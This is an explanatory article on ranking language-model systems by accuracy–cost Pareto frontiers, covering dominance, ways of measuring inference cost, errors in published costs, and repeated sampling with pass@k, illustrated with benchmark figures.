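# Accuracy–Cost Pareto Frontiers for Evaluating Language-Model Reasoning

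## Why accuracy alone does not rank systems

Researchers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of checking the results. The main figure they report is usually accuracy, the share of questions or tasks a model gets right. An accuracy–cost Pareto frontier is based on both accuracy and the cost of running a model on a question. A model is on the frontier if every more accurate model costs more and every cheaper model is less accurate.

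*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, October 2026) tested sixteen systems on 555 customer relationship management tasks: taking payments, processing returns, booking appointments and sorting out complaints. In each task, the system talks to a simulated customer and uses software tools to act on a database. It passes only if every check for that task succeeds. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took all the required steps but failed because it ran a $15.50 checkout twice, which doubled the loyalty points in the database.

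Gemini 3.8 Flash came first with 464 tasks (83.60%), and its whole run cost $16.12. Claude Opus 5 came second with 459 tasks (82.70%) for $191.00. GPT-5.6 Luna came eighth with 448 tasks (80.72%) for $4.77.

Opus 5 cost almost twelve times as much as Flash and passed five fewer tasks, so Flash is the better buy on these figures. Five tasks in 555 is a thin margin, but Flash also finished ahead in two repeat rounds. Flash and Luna are harder to rank, because Flash passed sixteen more tasks but cost more than three times as much. The same problem arises among the eight most accurate systems, which lie within 2.88 percentage points of one another but differ in cost by a factor of up to forty.

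### What a system is and what it spends

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words. Companies that sell access to a model charge by the token, at one rate for what the model reads and another for what it writes. Inference cost is the cost of running a trained model on a question, excluding the cost of training. Banerjee and colleagues multiplied each system's token counts by the published prices. They left out the tokens of the simulated customer and of the model that judged the replies, since a real user would pay for neither.

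Cost matters when interpreting an accuracy score because developers can often raise accuracy by using more test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. A model can write a longer chain of reasoning or attempt the question several times, so the same model could score differently under a different budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that many evaluations still set modest token budgets, allow one submission and report one score, and likens this to testing a human expert under severe time pressure.

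Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) concluded in *AI Agents That Matter* that researchers need to know a system's cost to interpret its accuracy, even if they have no interest in saving money. Calling a model again whenever its answer fails a test raises accuracy without any new idea. If a new design scores higher than an old one but also costs more to run, researchers cannot tell from accuracy alone whether the design or the extra spending caused the improvement.

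Accuracy and cost are properties of a system, which is a model together with its settings and any scaffold. A scaffold consists of the prompts, tools and control program that turn a model into an agent, a program that takes actions over many steps. In the customer-service tests, the scaffold sends each customer message to one of several specialist nodes, each with its own instructions and tools. The model then does up to ten rounds of reasoning and tool use before it replies. The same model could pass different tasks and cost a different amount with a different scaffold.

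*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a scaffold that had the coding agent Codex stop and report a difficulty before carrying on. With the same model and reasoning setting, this scaffold used more price-weighted tokens than the plain version in every comparison on two benchmarks. On one of them, ARC-AGI-3, the scaffolds with higher average scores also had higher average costs. The extra spending may have improved the scores, but better performance can also increase spending, because an agent that reaches a further level keeps working after a weaker run has stopped.

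Published results often omit inference cost. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, read twelve well-known benchmark papers and found that none of the eight about agents disclosed it in any form. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a score came from one attempt per task or from the best of a thousand. The sample is small and a single auditor scored it in one pass, but it includes some of the benchmarks that agent developers quote most.

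### Domination and the frontier

Write a(X) for the accuracy of system X and c(X) for its cost per question. System X *dominates* system Y when

a(X) ≥ a(Y) and c(X) ≤ c(Y), with at least one of the two inequalities strict.

In words, X is at least as accurate and at least as cheap, and strictly better on one of the two. The *Pareto frontier* of a set of tested systems S consists of the systems that no other member dominates:

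F(S) = { X in S : no Y in S dominates X }.

The name honours the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, although Francis Edgeworth had described the idea earlier (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018, *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*). *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) applies the same definition to language models, with error rate in place of accuracy.

Five invented systems make the definition concrete:

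| System | Accuracy | Inference cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | $0.02 |
| B | 72% | $0.10 |
| C | 70% | $0.25 |
| E | 74% | $0.50 |
| D | 85% | $0.90 |

B dominates C because it is more accurate (72% against 70%) and costs less ($0.10 against $0.25). Someone who cares only about accuracy and cost has no reason to run C. Sorting the systems from cheapest to most expensive and keeping only those more accurate than every cheaper system gives the whole frontier. A stays because nothing is cheaper, and B stays because 72% beats 60%. C drops out because it is less accurate than B. E is two points more accurate than B, and D is more accurate than E, so both stay. The frontier is therefore A, B, E and D. On a chart with cost on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical, these four form a staircase that climbs to the right, and C lies below the step that starts at B.

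Five systems make ten pairs. Accuracy alone ranks all ten, in the order D, E, B, C, A, and so does cost alone, in the order A, B, C, E, D. When there are no ties, one system dominates another exactly when both rankings place it higher. Only B and C are in the same order in both rankings, so domination leaves the other nine pairs unranked.

Dominance is a strict partial order. It is strict because no system dominates itself, and partial because some pairs of systems have no order between them. Accuracy alone gives a total order when no two scores tie, which means it ranks every pair. A strict partial order must also be transitive, so if X dominates Y and Y dominates Z, then X dominates Z.

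Two systems can be unranked against each other without being equally good. A is unranked against both B and C, yet B beats C outright. If "unranked" meant "equally good", B and C would both be as good as A and therefore as good as each other, but B is better than C.

Systems off the frontier can be safely discarded because, for each one, some system on the frontier is at least as accurate and costs no more. Each system off the frontier has another that dominates it. If that one is also off the frontier, a third system dominates it, and so on. Because dominance is transitive, this chain can never return to an earlier system, and each system in it dominates all the earlier ones. The list of systems is finite, so the chain must end at a system on the frontier, which dominates the first. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) proves a related result, that a finite set of models has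 exactly one frontier.

Definitions of dominance vary slightly between papers, mostly over ties. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) removes a model only if another is strictly better on every objective, because a user who cares about a single objective, on which two models tie, has no performance reason to discard either. This works when the objectives are skills such as coding and mathematics and users can compare prices afterwards, but it works less well when price is already one of the objectives. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each passed 451 of the 555 customer-service tasks, for $72.41, $92.62 and $106.95. Sonnet 5 dominates the other two under the standard definition but not under the stricter one, because the scores tie. Yet a buyer seems to have little reason to keep considering the $106.95 option. Kapoor and colleagues also depart from the standard definition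 by requiring differences to be statistically significant and by counting a mixture of two agents, each answering a share of the questions, as a competitor.

### The frontier in real results

Thirteen of the sixteen customer-service systems have a price. Sorted by cost, they give this picture:

| System | Cost of the full run | Accuracy | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | $2.14 | 64.32% | none |
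| GPT-5.6 Luna | $4.77 | 80.72% | none |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $5.86 | 79.10% | Luna |
| Nemotron Super 3 120B | $8.60 | 65.59% | Luna and GPT-5.4 Nano |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $16.12 | 83.60% | none |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $40.62 | 76.04% | Flash, Luna and others |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $51.59 | 81.62% | Flash |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | $61.50 | 79.10% | Flash, Luna and others |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $71.40 | 81.98% | Flash |
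| Claude Sonnet 5 | $72.41 | 81.26% | Flash and others |
| GPT-5.5 | $92.62 | 81.26% | Flash and others |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $106.95 | 81.26% | Flash and others |
| Claude Opus 5 | $191.00 | 82.70% | Flash |

Three systems are on the frontier. Flash alone rules out eight of the other ten, which are all the systems that cost more than it did. The frontier may look odd next to the accuracy ranking, because it excludes Opus 5, which is second on accuracy, and includes GPT-4.1 Nano, which is tied for last. Nano is on the frontier only because it was the cheapest. A program that returned a blank answer at no cost would be on it too, so being on the frontier does not show that a system is good.

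One system dominates the other in only 25 of the 78 pairs among these thirteen systems, so domination settles fewer comparisons than one might expect from the short frontier.

The remaining three systems ran on self-hosted hardware and have no price per token, so their position relative to the frontier is unknown. The most accurate of them, Inkling Small NVFP4, scored 79.64%, just below Luna. It would join the frontier only if its run cost less than $4.77. If the run cost $2.14 or less, it would also replace GPT-4.1 Nano on the frontier.

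Prices vary far more in other applications. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) covers a narrow language task, deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses. On the high-accuracy part of its frontier, the cheapest system gets 85.6% right at $8.80 per million items, and the most accurate, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, gets 95.6% right at $10,700 per million. Neither dominates the other, although one costs over 1,200 times as much. Between them, accuracy rises steeply with price and then levels off, so most of the available accuracy comes well below the highest prices. The difference in cost is negligible for a researcher who runs the test once but matters to a company that processes text at scale.

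Which systems are on the frontier also depends on what the axes measure. When Banerjee and colleagues plotted accuracy against tokens used, Flash was the only system on the frontier, because it had the highest accuracy and used the fewest tokens per task, about 24,000. Luna used more tokens than Flash and is on the dollar frontier only because its tokens are cheaper.

Which models are on the frontier also depends on how success is defined. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports on eighteen models that attempted 507 business tasks twenty times each. When success means passing a single attempt, and cost is measured in dollars per successful attempt, the frontier consists of GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. When success means passing all twenty attempts, and cost is measured per task passed all twenty times, GPT-6 Astra replaces GPT-5.6 Sol. The single-attempt frontier suits an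 office that can check and repeat failed work, but the twenty-attempt frontier would be more useful to one that needs the same job to go right every time.

### What the plot leaves open

Anyone acting on a frontier has to decide how far to trust the plotted points and how to choose among the systems on it.

The plotted costs and accuracies can be wrong without readers noticing. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recomputed costs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public site that reports cost beside accuracy. The leaderboard's software had counted some model calls twice, which exactly doubled the recorded usage in 70 of 134 runs and left 46 correct. One run listed at $149.98 had really cost $74.99, and either figure looks plausible for fifty airline-booking tasks. Doubling every cost would not have changed any comparison, because the same systems would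 still be cheaper, but doubling only some costs can change which systems dominate others. In the invented example, if D really cost $0.45 and had been recorded at $0.90, D would dominate E once the error was corrected, and the frontier would shrink to A, B and D. Accuracy is also uncertain, because a benchmark has a limited number of questions and a small gap between two systems may be due to chance.

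Even with perfect measurements, A, B, E and D would remain unranked. Zellinger and Thomson's main complaint about frontiers is that they provide no way to compare a cheap, error-prone model with an expensive, accurate one. Frontiers have this limitation because domination, as Emmerich and Deutz explain, compares options without any information about the user's preferences, so it cannot settle a trade-off on which users reasonably differ. Users have to supply that preference themselves. They can do so in advance, with a rule that combines accuracy and cost into a single score and so ranks every system, or they can look at the frontier first and then decide whether D's extra thirteen points over B are worth another $0.80 a question.

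## How inference cost is measured

A buyer deciding whether thirteen more points of accuracy are worth another $0.80 per question relies on someone's measurement of that cost. Evaluators usually measure inference cost in tokens, floating-point operations, dollars or elapsed time. The choice of measure can change the frontier, as it did for the customer-service systems, which formed a different frontier in tokens than in dollars.

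### Tokens

Tokens are the easiest unit to record, because model providers report a count with every reply. Price changes do not affect the count, so developers can use it to check whether a new version of their agent does the same work with less text. It is less suitable for comparing different models, which may split the same text into different numbers of tokens and need different amounts of computation per token.

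A simple total also adds together tokens that cost very different amounts. An agent calls its model many times per task, and each call usually resends the full history so far, including earlier tool results. In SyFI's *TraceLab*, a University of Washington collection of coding-agent records, the average call to Claude repeated about 194,000 tokens of earlier text, added about 8,500 new ones and produced 690 tokens of output.

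Providers use a prompt cache to avoid reprocessing repeated text. They store intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when a later request begins with the same text. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) covers 693 agent runs in which 99.0% of all tokens were input and 94.9% of that input came from the cache, so the hardware had to process only 6.0% of all tokens.

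Output is also hard to break down. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and providers bill those steps as output. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that providers do not reliably report reasoning tokens separately, so it mainly compares completion tokens, which include everything a model writes.

### Weighted tokens

A count becomes more informative if each kind of token has its own weight. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, defined a unit called *weighted tokens* in an appendix to its 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the weights as 100% for output tokens, 23% for unique input tokens and 2% for total input tokens:

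weighted tokens = O + 0.23U + 0.02I

Here O is the number of output tokens, U is the number of new input tokens, and I is the total number of input tokens, including repeated ones each time the agent sends them. A new input token is included in both U and I, so it counts as a quarter of an output token when it first appears and as a fiftieth each time the agent sends it again.

These weights are close to the price ratios of some commercial models. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives OpenAI's prices for GPT-6 Astra as $50 per million output tokens, $10 per million uncached input tokens and $1 per million cached input tokens. An uncached input token therefore costs 0.20 times as much as an output token, and a cached one costs 0.02 times as much.

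Suppose an agent run uses 10,000 output tokens and 200,000 input tokens, of which 150,000 are repeated text read from the cache. The raw total is 210,000 tokens. The weighted total is 10,000 (output) + 0.23 × 50,000 (uncached input) + 0.02 × 200,000 (all input), or 25,500.

CAISI gives every model the same budget, measured in weighted tokens. The limit is 500,000 per task on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and one million on two other benchmarks. This kind of budget suits an evaluator that runs downloaded models on its own servers, as CAISI does with DeepSeek's, because no provider charges it for using them.

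Other evaluators choose different weights. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make code run faster, offers three sets because earlier work had counted token costs in incompatible ways. GitHub's *Effective Tokens Specification* counts each output token as four input tokens. For the run above, the results are:

| Convention | New input | Cached input | Output | Count for the run |
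|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, weighted tokens | 0.25 | 0.02 | 1 | 25,500 |
| *HPCAgent-Bench*, effective | 1 | 0 | 1 | 60,000 |
| *HPCAgent-Bench*, billed | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 75,000 |
| GitHub, effective tokens | 1 | 0.1 | 4 | 105,000 |
| *HPCAgent-Bench*, total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 210,000 |

Some of the spread comes only from scale, since CAISI counts in output tokens and GitHub in input tokens. But the weights also affect comparisons between runs. An agent that reads little and writes a lot looks much worse when output counts four times as much as input. GitHub requires anyone who reports effective tokens to disclose the weights, which is sensible because "effective" has two different meanings in this table.

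Fixed weights match some models' prices poorly. In May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro's input price was half its output price, whereas CAISI's weights imply a quarter. At DeepSeek's prices, the example run costs as much as 35,600 output tokens. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) instead calculates the input weight from the tested model's prices, which gives 0.17 for GPT-5.4 mini. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026) does the same for three families of models. The weights then match each model's bill, but one unit is worth a different amount of money for each model, so comparing costs across models still requires their prices.

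### Floating-point operations

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training. Generating a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, so a model with N active parameters uses about 2N FLOPs per token.

Inference compute depends on the number of active parameters because many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion per token, according to Stoyanovich's written testimony to the US Congress. Each generated token therefore takes about 74 billion FLOPs, compared with the 1.3 trillion it would take if all the parameters were active.

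Unlike token counts, FLOPs reflect model size. Si, Lee and Bastani (2026), in *Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning*, tested two open Qwen models on grade-school mathematics problems. The model with 7 billion parameters got 94.6% right and used 4.42 trillion FLOPs per problem. The one with 1.5 billion got 85.2% right and used 0.97 trillion. Dividing by 2N, where N is the number of parameters, gives roughly 320 generated tokens per problem for both, so a token count would not have shown the difference in compute.

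This unit suits researchers who compare methods on open models, because prices and hardware speed do not affect it. It is much harder to use for closed models, whose developers seldom publish N. Si and colleagues switched to API charges (what a provider bills for calls to its model) when they combined a Qwen model with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. In those results, the Qwen model costs nothing when it runs alone, although it still needed hardware and electricity.

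The 2N rule also leaves out the computation spent processing the prompt when evaluators apply it only to generated tokens. That omission is small for a short mathematics problem but large for an agent. In the power-electronics runs, about five of every six tokens the hardware processed were new input. The rule also does not count the time chips spend moving data, so two runs with equal FLOPs may differ in time and energy.

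### Dollars at list price

Dollars are the natural unit for a buyer, who has to compare the cost of a system with other uses of the money. Evaluators normally work them out from token counts and the provider's published prices. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, use this formula for the cost C of a model call:

C = (I − R − W)·p_I + R·p_R + W·p_W + O·p_O

- I is the number of input tokens, including any that the provider reads from or writes to the cache.
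- R is the number of input tokens read from the cache.
- W is the number of input tokens written to the cache for later use.
- O is the number of output tokens, including reasoning.
- p_I, p_R, p_W and p_O are the prices per token for ordinary input, cache reads, cache writes and output.

The first term subtracts cached tokens so that they are not charged again as ordinary input. Some providers bill cache writes as ordinary input, in which case W can be set to zero.

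In its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used prices of $1.74 per million uncached input tokens, $0.0145 per million cached ones and $3.48 per million output tokens. The example run then costs:

| Part of the run | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 50,000 | $1.74 | $0.0870 |
| Cached input | 150,000 | $0.0145 | $0.0022 |
| Output | 10,000 | $3.48 | $0.0348 |
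| Total | 210,000 | | $0.1240 |

The run costs about $0.12. If an evaluator ignored the cache and charged all 200,000 input tokens at $1.74 per million, the estimate would be $0.38, about three times the actual cost.

Pricing cached input tokens at the full rate overstates cost, and the error grows as agents reuse more of their context. In one condition reported in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, GPT-6 Astra used an average of 12.74 million input tokens per StarCraft combat scenario, of which 12.59 million came from the cache. The average cost per scenario was $17.13, but it would have been about $130 without the cache discount. Even with the discount, cached tokens accounted for almost three quarters of the $17.13.

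Cache use can change which of two models is cheaper. In the same CAISI evaluation, GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75 per million uncached input tokens, $0.075 per million cached input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. With the token counts of the example run, it would cost $0.09, less than DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek would be cheaper if more than about 89% of the input came from the cache, because its cached tokens cost so little. Many agents exceed that share, including those in the power-electronics runs.

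Two models rarely use the same number of tokens, so evaluators have to measure complete runs. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The comparison includes only tasks that both models solved. This makes the costs easier to compare, but it leaves out failed attempts, which customers also pay for.

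A list price reflects a provider's business decisions as well as the resources a model uses. Providers may subsidise a model or cut its price, and they can trade price against service quality. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief* argues that a provider can reach almost any price per token by changing how it serves a model. For example, serving more users at once on the same chips lowers the cost of each token but makes everyone wait longer.

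### Elapsed time

Elapsed time is the time between giving a system a task and getting the result. It matters most to people waiting for an answer and to companies whose other work cannot start until the agent finishes. It is the hardest of these units to reproduce because it depends on the provider's hardware and how busy the service is.

The number of tokens does not determine how long a task takes. An agent that makes ten calls at once may finish long before one that makes them one after another. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, point out that long contexts and chains of calls add delays that do not appear in the token bill.

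Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, recorded tokens, dollars and time for the same runs, which makes it possible to compare the units directly. They gave seven models 161 tasks that involved practical work with software services, such as sorting email and scheduling, and ran each task three times. The last column of this table is the share of tasks that a model passed all three times:

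| Model | Tokens per run | Cost per run | Time per run | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 114,000 | $0.63 | 189 s | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 142,000 | $0.47 | 86 s | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 183,000 | $0.54 | 137 s | 60.2% |
| GLM 5 Turbo | 89,000 | $0.11 | 53 s | 57.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 227,000 | $0.51 | 86 s | 55.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82,000 | $0.05 | 67 s | 48.4% |
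| DeepSeek V3.2 | 237,000 | $0.07 | 204 s | 42.2% |

DeepSeek V3.2 used about twice as many tokens as Claude Opus 4.6 but cost a ninth as much, because its average price per token was about nineteen times lower. In nine of the 21 possible pairs among the seven models, the model that used more tokens cost less.

The frontier also changes with the unit. In dollars, it consists of Gemini 3 Flash, GLM 5 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. In tokens, Sonnet drops out because Opus used fewer tokens and passed more tasks. In seconds, Sonnet returns and Gemini 3 Flash drops out, because GLM 5 Turbo was faster and more accurate. A company that processes email overnight could choose Gemini 3 Flash to save money, but someone who cares only about speed and accuracy would do better with GLM 5 Turbo.

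A low price per token does not guarantee a low cost per task, because the cost also depends on how many tokens a model needs to complete the task. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, one American model in the 2025 evaluation cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for a similar level of performance.

### Errors in published costs

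Published costs may not be comparable even when they are all in dollars. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated costs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from its token logs, using one set of prices for each model. Over 333 runs, the median ratio of published cost to recalculated cost was 1.00. But in about one run in twenty, the published cost was at least five times the recalculated one, and in the worst case it was 11.7 times as high.

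That run had a published cost of $489.29 and a recalculated cost of $41.76. For another, the published cost was $1,789.67 and the recalculated cost was $180.13. In both, the token totals are what one would expect if the software had counted cached tokens twice. This can happen when a program receives an input count that already includes cached tokens, charges all of it at the full price, and then adds the cached tokens again. In the StarCraft runs, that mistake would turn $17.13 into about $143. This fault is different from the double-counted model calls that Liu found on the same leaderboard.

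Old prices caused another large gap. For sixteen runs of OpenAI's o3 model, the leaderboard used prices of $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI later cut these to $2 and $8, so the same tokens cost a fifth as much. Some of the runs took place after the cut but still used the old prices. The old prices are correct for working out what a run cost before the cut, but a buyer choosing a model afterwards needs the new ones. A chart that mixes the two is misleading for either purpose.

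A fivefold error is large enough to change a frontier. In the Claw-Eval results, GLM 5 Turbo cost about a fifth as much as GPT-5.4, so overstating its cost fivefold would make it look slightly more expensive.

Evaluators can also misestimate costs by choosing the wrong tasks. Running every task is expensive, so some evaluators run only those of medium difficulty, which best distinguish systems because almost all systems pass the easy tasks and fail the hard ones. Srinivasan and Menzies tested this approach on 48 software-repair tasks by selecting those that 30% to 70% of runs had solved. The resulting estimates of the full cost were typically 20.4% too low.

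The estimates were low because the selection left out the hardest tasks, which were also the most expensive. An attempt at one of the 20 hardest tasks cost $4.38 on average, compared with $2.59 for a medium-difficulty task. Stuck agents often keep reading files, changing code and running tests, which uses tokens.

The 20.4% figure comes from an idealised case in which the evaluator already knows how difficult every task is. A more realistic version, which first ran a random sample to estimate difficulty, underestimated cost by only 2.7%. Random sampling alone underestimated it by 1.5%. The best approach used the medium-difficulty tasks to compare accuracy and a separate random sample to estimate cost. Its cost estimate was within 1% of the true figure on these tasks.

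The recalculated costs are estimates rather than the amounts actually paid, but they provide a consistent basis for comparison. Srinivasan and Menzies could not recover token records for 42 runs, and where the logs recorded cache use only for a whole run, they had to divide it among the tasks.

### What the API bill leaves out

The formula covers only what a provider charges for tokens, but an agent may also use paid search services, databases or rented computers to run its code. Someone who hosts an open model pays for hardware instead of tokens, and the cost per question depends heavily on how busy that hardware is.

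Checking a model's output by hand can cost more than running the model. At a wage of $30 an hour, two minutes of checking costs $1, more than a run of any of the seven models in Claw-Eval. If people have to check every answer, the difference between a $0.05 run and a $0.11 run hardly matters, and the more accurate system may well be cheaper overall because it leaves fewer errors to correct.

Liu and Li treat risk as a separate part of an agent's cost, because deleting data may take very few tokens but cause permanent damage. Claude Sonnet 4.6's duplicate checkout in the customer-service tests is a mild example of this risk. The extra call cost very little, but the shop would have had to find and reverse the second payment.

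Developing a system also has one-off costs, such as writing prompts, tuning a scaffold and testing alternatives. If these total F dollars and the system later handles n tasks at c dollars each, the full cost per task is c + F/n. In the Srinivasan and Menzies data, running all 34 candidate systems on the 48 software-repair tasks cost $5,399.89. That would add $5.40 per task over 1,000 later tasks, but only five cents over 100,000. A small team with few tasks to run may therefore do better with a system that works well without tuning, even if each run costs more.

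The cost of a model that judges answers can be left out if the model only grades the results of an evaluation. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) leaves out the charges for its GPT-5.5 judge, and Banerjee and colleagues also left out the charges for their judge. But if a system calls a judge to choose among its own answers, the cost should be included because the customer pays for it.

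### What a cost report needs

Srinivasan and Menzies recommend preserving the token usage for each task, the method of counting cached tokens and the prices. Together with the omissions described above, this suggests that a reproducible report should contain:

- the exact model version, reasoning setting, scaffold and spending limits;
- token counts for each task, with separate figures for uncached input, cache reads, cache writes and output;
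- every price, with its source and date, and any discounts for caching, large batches or quiet hours;
- the tasks that the figure covers, including failures and retries;
- any tools, judges, hosting, set-up work or human checking, with a statement of whether the total includes them.

Elapsed time should come with a description of the hardware or provider. For weighted tokens, readers also need the weights.

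A paper can state its pricing assumptions in a few sentences. *SKILL-DISCO* (2026), for example, reports that its prices came from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis on 23 May 2026, that cached input cost a tenth of the normal rate, and that it applied no batch discounts.

The token counts are the most important part, because anyone can use them to recalculate the cost when prices change. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro's peak prices were $1.32 per million input tokens and $3.96 per million output tokens by 23 September 2026. Without a cache discount, the example run would cost $0.30 at those prices, down from $0.38 in May. A reader who had only the $0.38 total could not calculate the new cost, because the input price had fallen while the output price had risen.

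## Buying accuracy with repeated sampling

So far each system has been a single point on the chart, with one accuracy and one cost. But a developer can get many points out of one model by asking it the same question several times and choosing among the answers. Language models pick each token partly at random, so two attempts at a question usually differ, and one may be right where the other is wrong. This method, repeated sampling, has two steps:

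1. The developer sends the same question to the model k times and collects k answers.
2. A selection rule picks the answer to return. A majority vote takes the most common answer. Best-of-k selection takes the answer that a second model scores highest. With a verifier, such as a test suite or a proof checker, the system returns an answer that the verifier accepts.

If one attempt costs c dollars, k attempts cost about k × c, plus the cost of selecting an answer. Each value of k gives a point with its own cost and accuracy. Joining these points gives a *score curve*, which shows a system's accuracy as a function of its cost per question.

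### Coverage and pass@k

*Coverage* is the share of questions for which at least one of the k answers is right. It is an upper limit on accuracy, because no selection rule can return a right answer that the model never produced. Suppose a model has probability p of answering a question correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one right answer is

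1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.3, the chance that at least one succeeds is 30% with one attempt, 51% with two, 83% with five and 97% with ten. The second attempt adds 21 percentage points, and the tenth adds only about one.

Evaluators often call coverage with k samples *pass@k*. They do not know p, so they have to estimate it by running each question N times and counting the C right answers. Putting C/N into the formula gives results that are too low on average, because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, and random errors in p therefore raise the average failure rate. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, used a standard estimator that avoids this bias. For each question, it is

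pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

"N choose k" is the number of ways to pick k of the N answers, and the fraction is the share of those groups that contain only wrong answers. With N = 10, C = 3 and k = 5, 21 of the 252 groups contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 91.7%. Using C/N would have given 83.2%. Averaging the estimates over all questions gives the benchmark's pass@k.

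The estimator works only when k is no larger than N. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that adding more questions does not remove this limit if each still gets only N attempts. After ten attempts, a question that the model solves once in a thousand tries usually looks the same as one that it never solves, but over 10,000 attempts the model would almost certainly solve the first at least once. Any forecast of pass@k for k above N therefore depends on an assumption about how often the model solves the hardest questions.

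### Why the average success rate misleads

Coverage depends on how a model's successes are spread over the questions. Suppose a model averages 30% with one attempt on each of two benchmarks. On the first, the probability p of a correct answer in one attempt is 0.3 for every question, and five samples cover 83% of the questions. On the second, p is 0.6 for half the questions and 0 for the rest, so five samples cover 49.5%, and no number of samples can cover more than 50%.

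Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that putting the average success rate into the formula gives an upper bound on coverage. With more than one attempt, real coverage reaches the bound only if every question is equally hard. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found a large gap for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. The model solved 27% of them on an average attempt, which would give 96% coverage after ten attempts if all the problems were equally hard. Measured coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

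Uneven difficulty also affects cost. A system with a verifier can stop as soon as the verifier accepts an answer, so it makes few attempts on easy questions and uses every allowed attempt on impossible ones. With a perfect verifier and a limit of five attempts, the model makes 2.8 attempts on average when p = 0.3 for every question, and 3.3 on the half-impossible benchmark. Raising the limit on that benchmark from five attempts to fifty increases the average to about 26 and adds only half a percentage point of coverage.

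METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, points out that a fixed budget per task and an average budget that adapts to difficulty produce different score curves. A chart should therefore state whether every question received k attempts or the system stopped early. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) explains how to convert pass@k into coverage at a given total cost, which is closer to what a buyer needs.

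### The Large Language Monkeys experiment

Brown and colleagues' experiment made repeated sampling a standard topic in the study of inference cost. They used five benchmarks covering grade-school math word problems (GSM8K), harder math word problems (MATH), formal proofs, competitive programming (CodeContests) and real software bugs (SWE-bench Lite). Most models made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem. Each attempt at a software bug required a full agent run, so the researchers limited these to 250 per bug.

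| Model | Benchmark | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 27% | 98.4% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250) |

The last result attracted attention because the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43% of the bugs. But none of the Pythia models, a family of small research models, solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts.

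Coverage rose smoothly enough for Brown and colleagues to fit a formula, which is equivalent to

coverage ≈ exp(−a·k^(−b))

where a and b are positive constants for a particular model and benchmark. The negative logarithm of coverage then falls by the same factor each time k grows tenfold, a pattern known as a power law. Llama-3-8B-Instruct covered 82.9% of the MATH problems with 100 samples and 98.4% with 10,000, which corresponds to b of about 0.54. Extending that curve back to one sample gives 11% instead of the true 27%, so the formula is only a rough guide outside the range that someone has measured.

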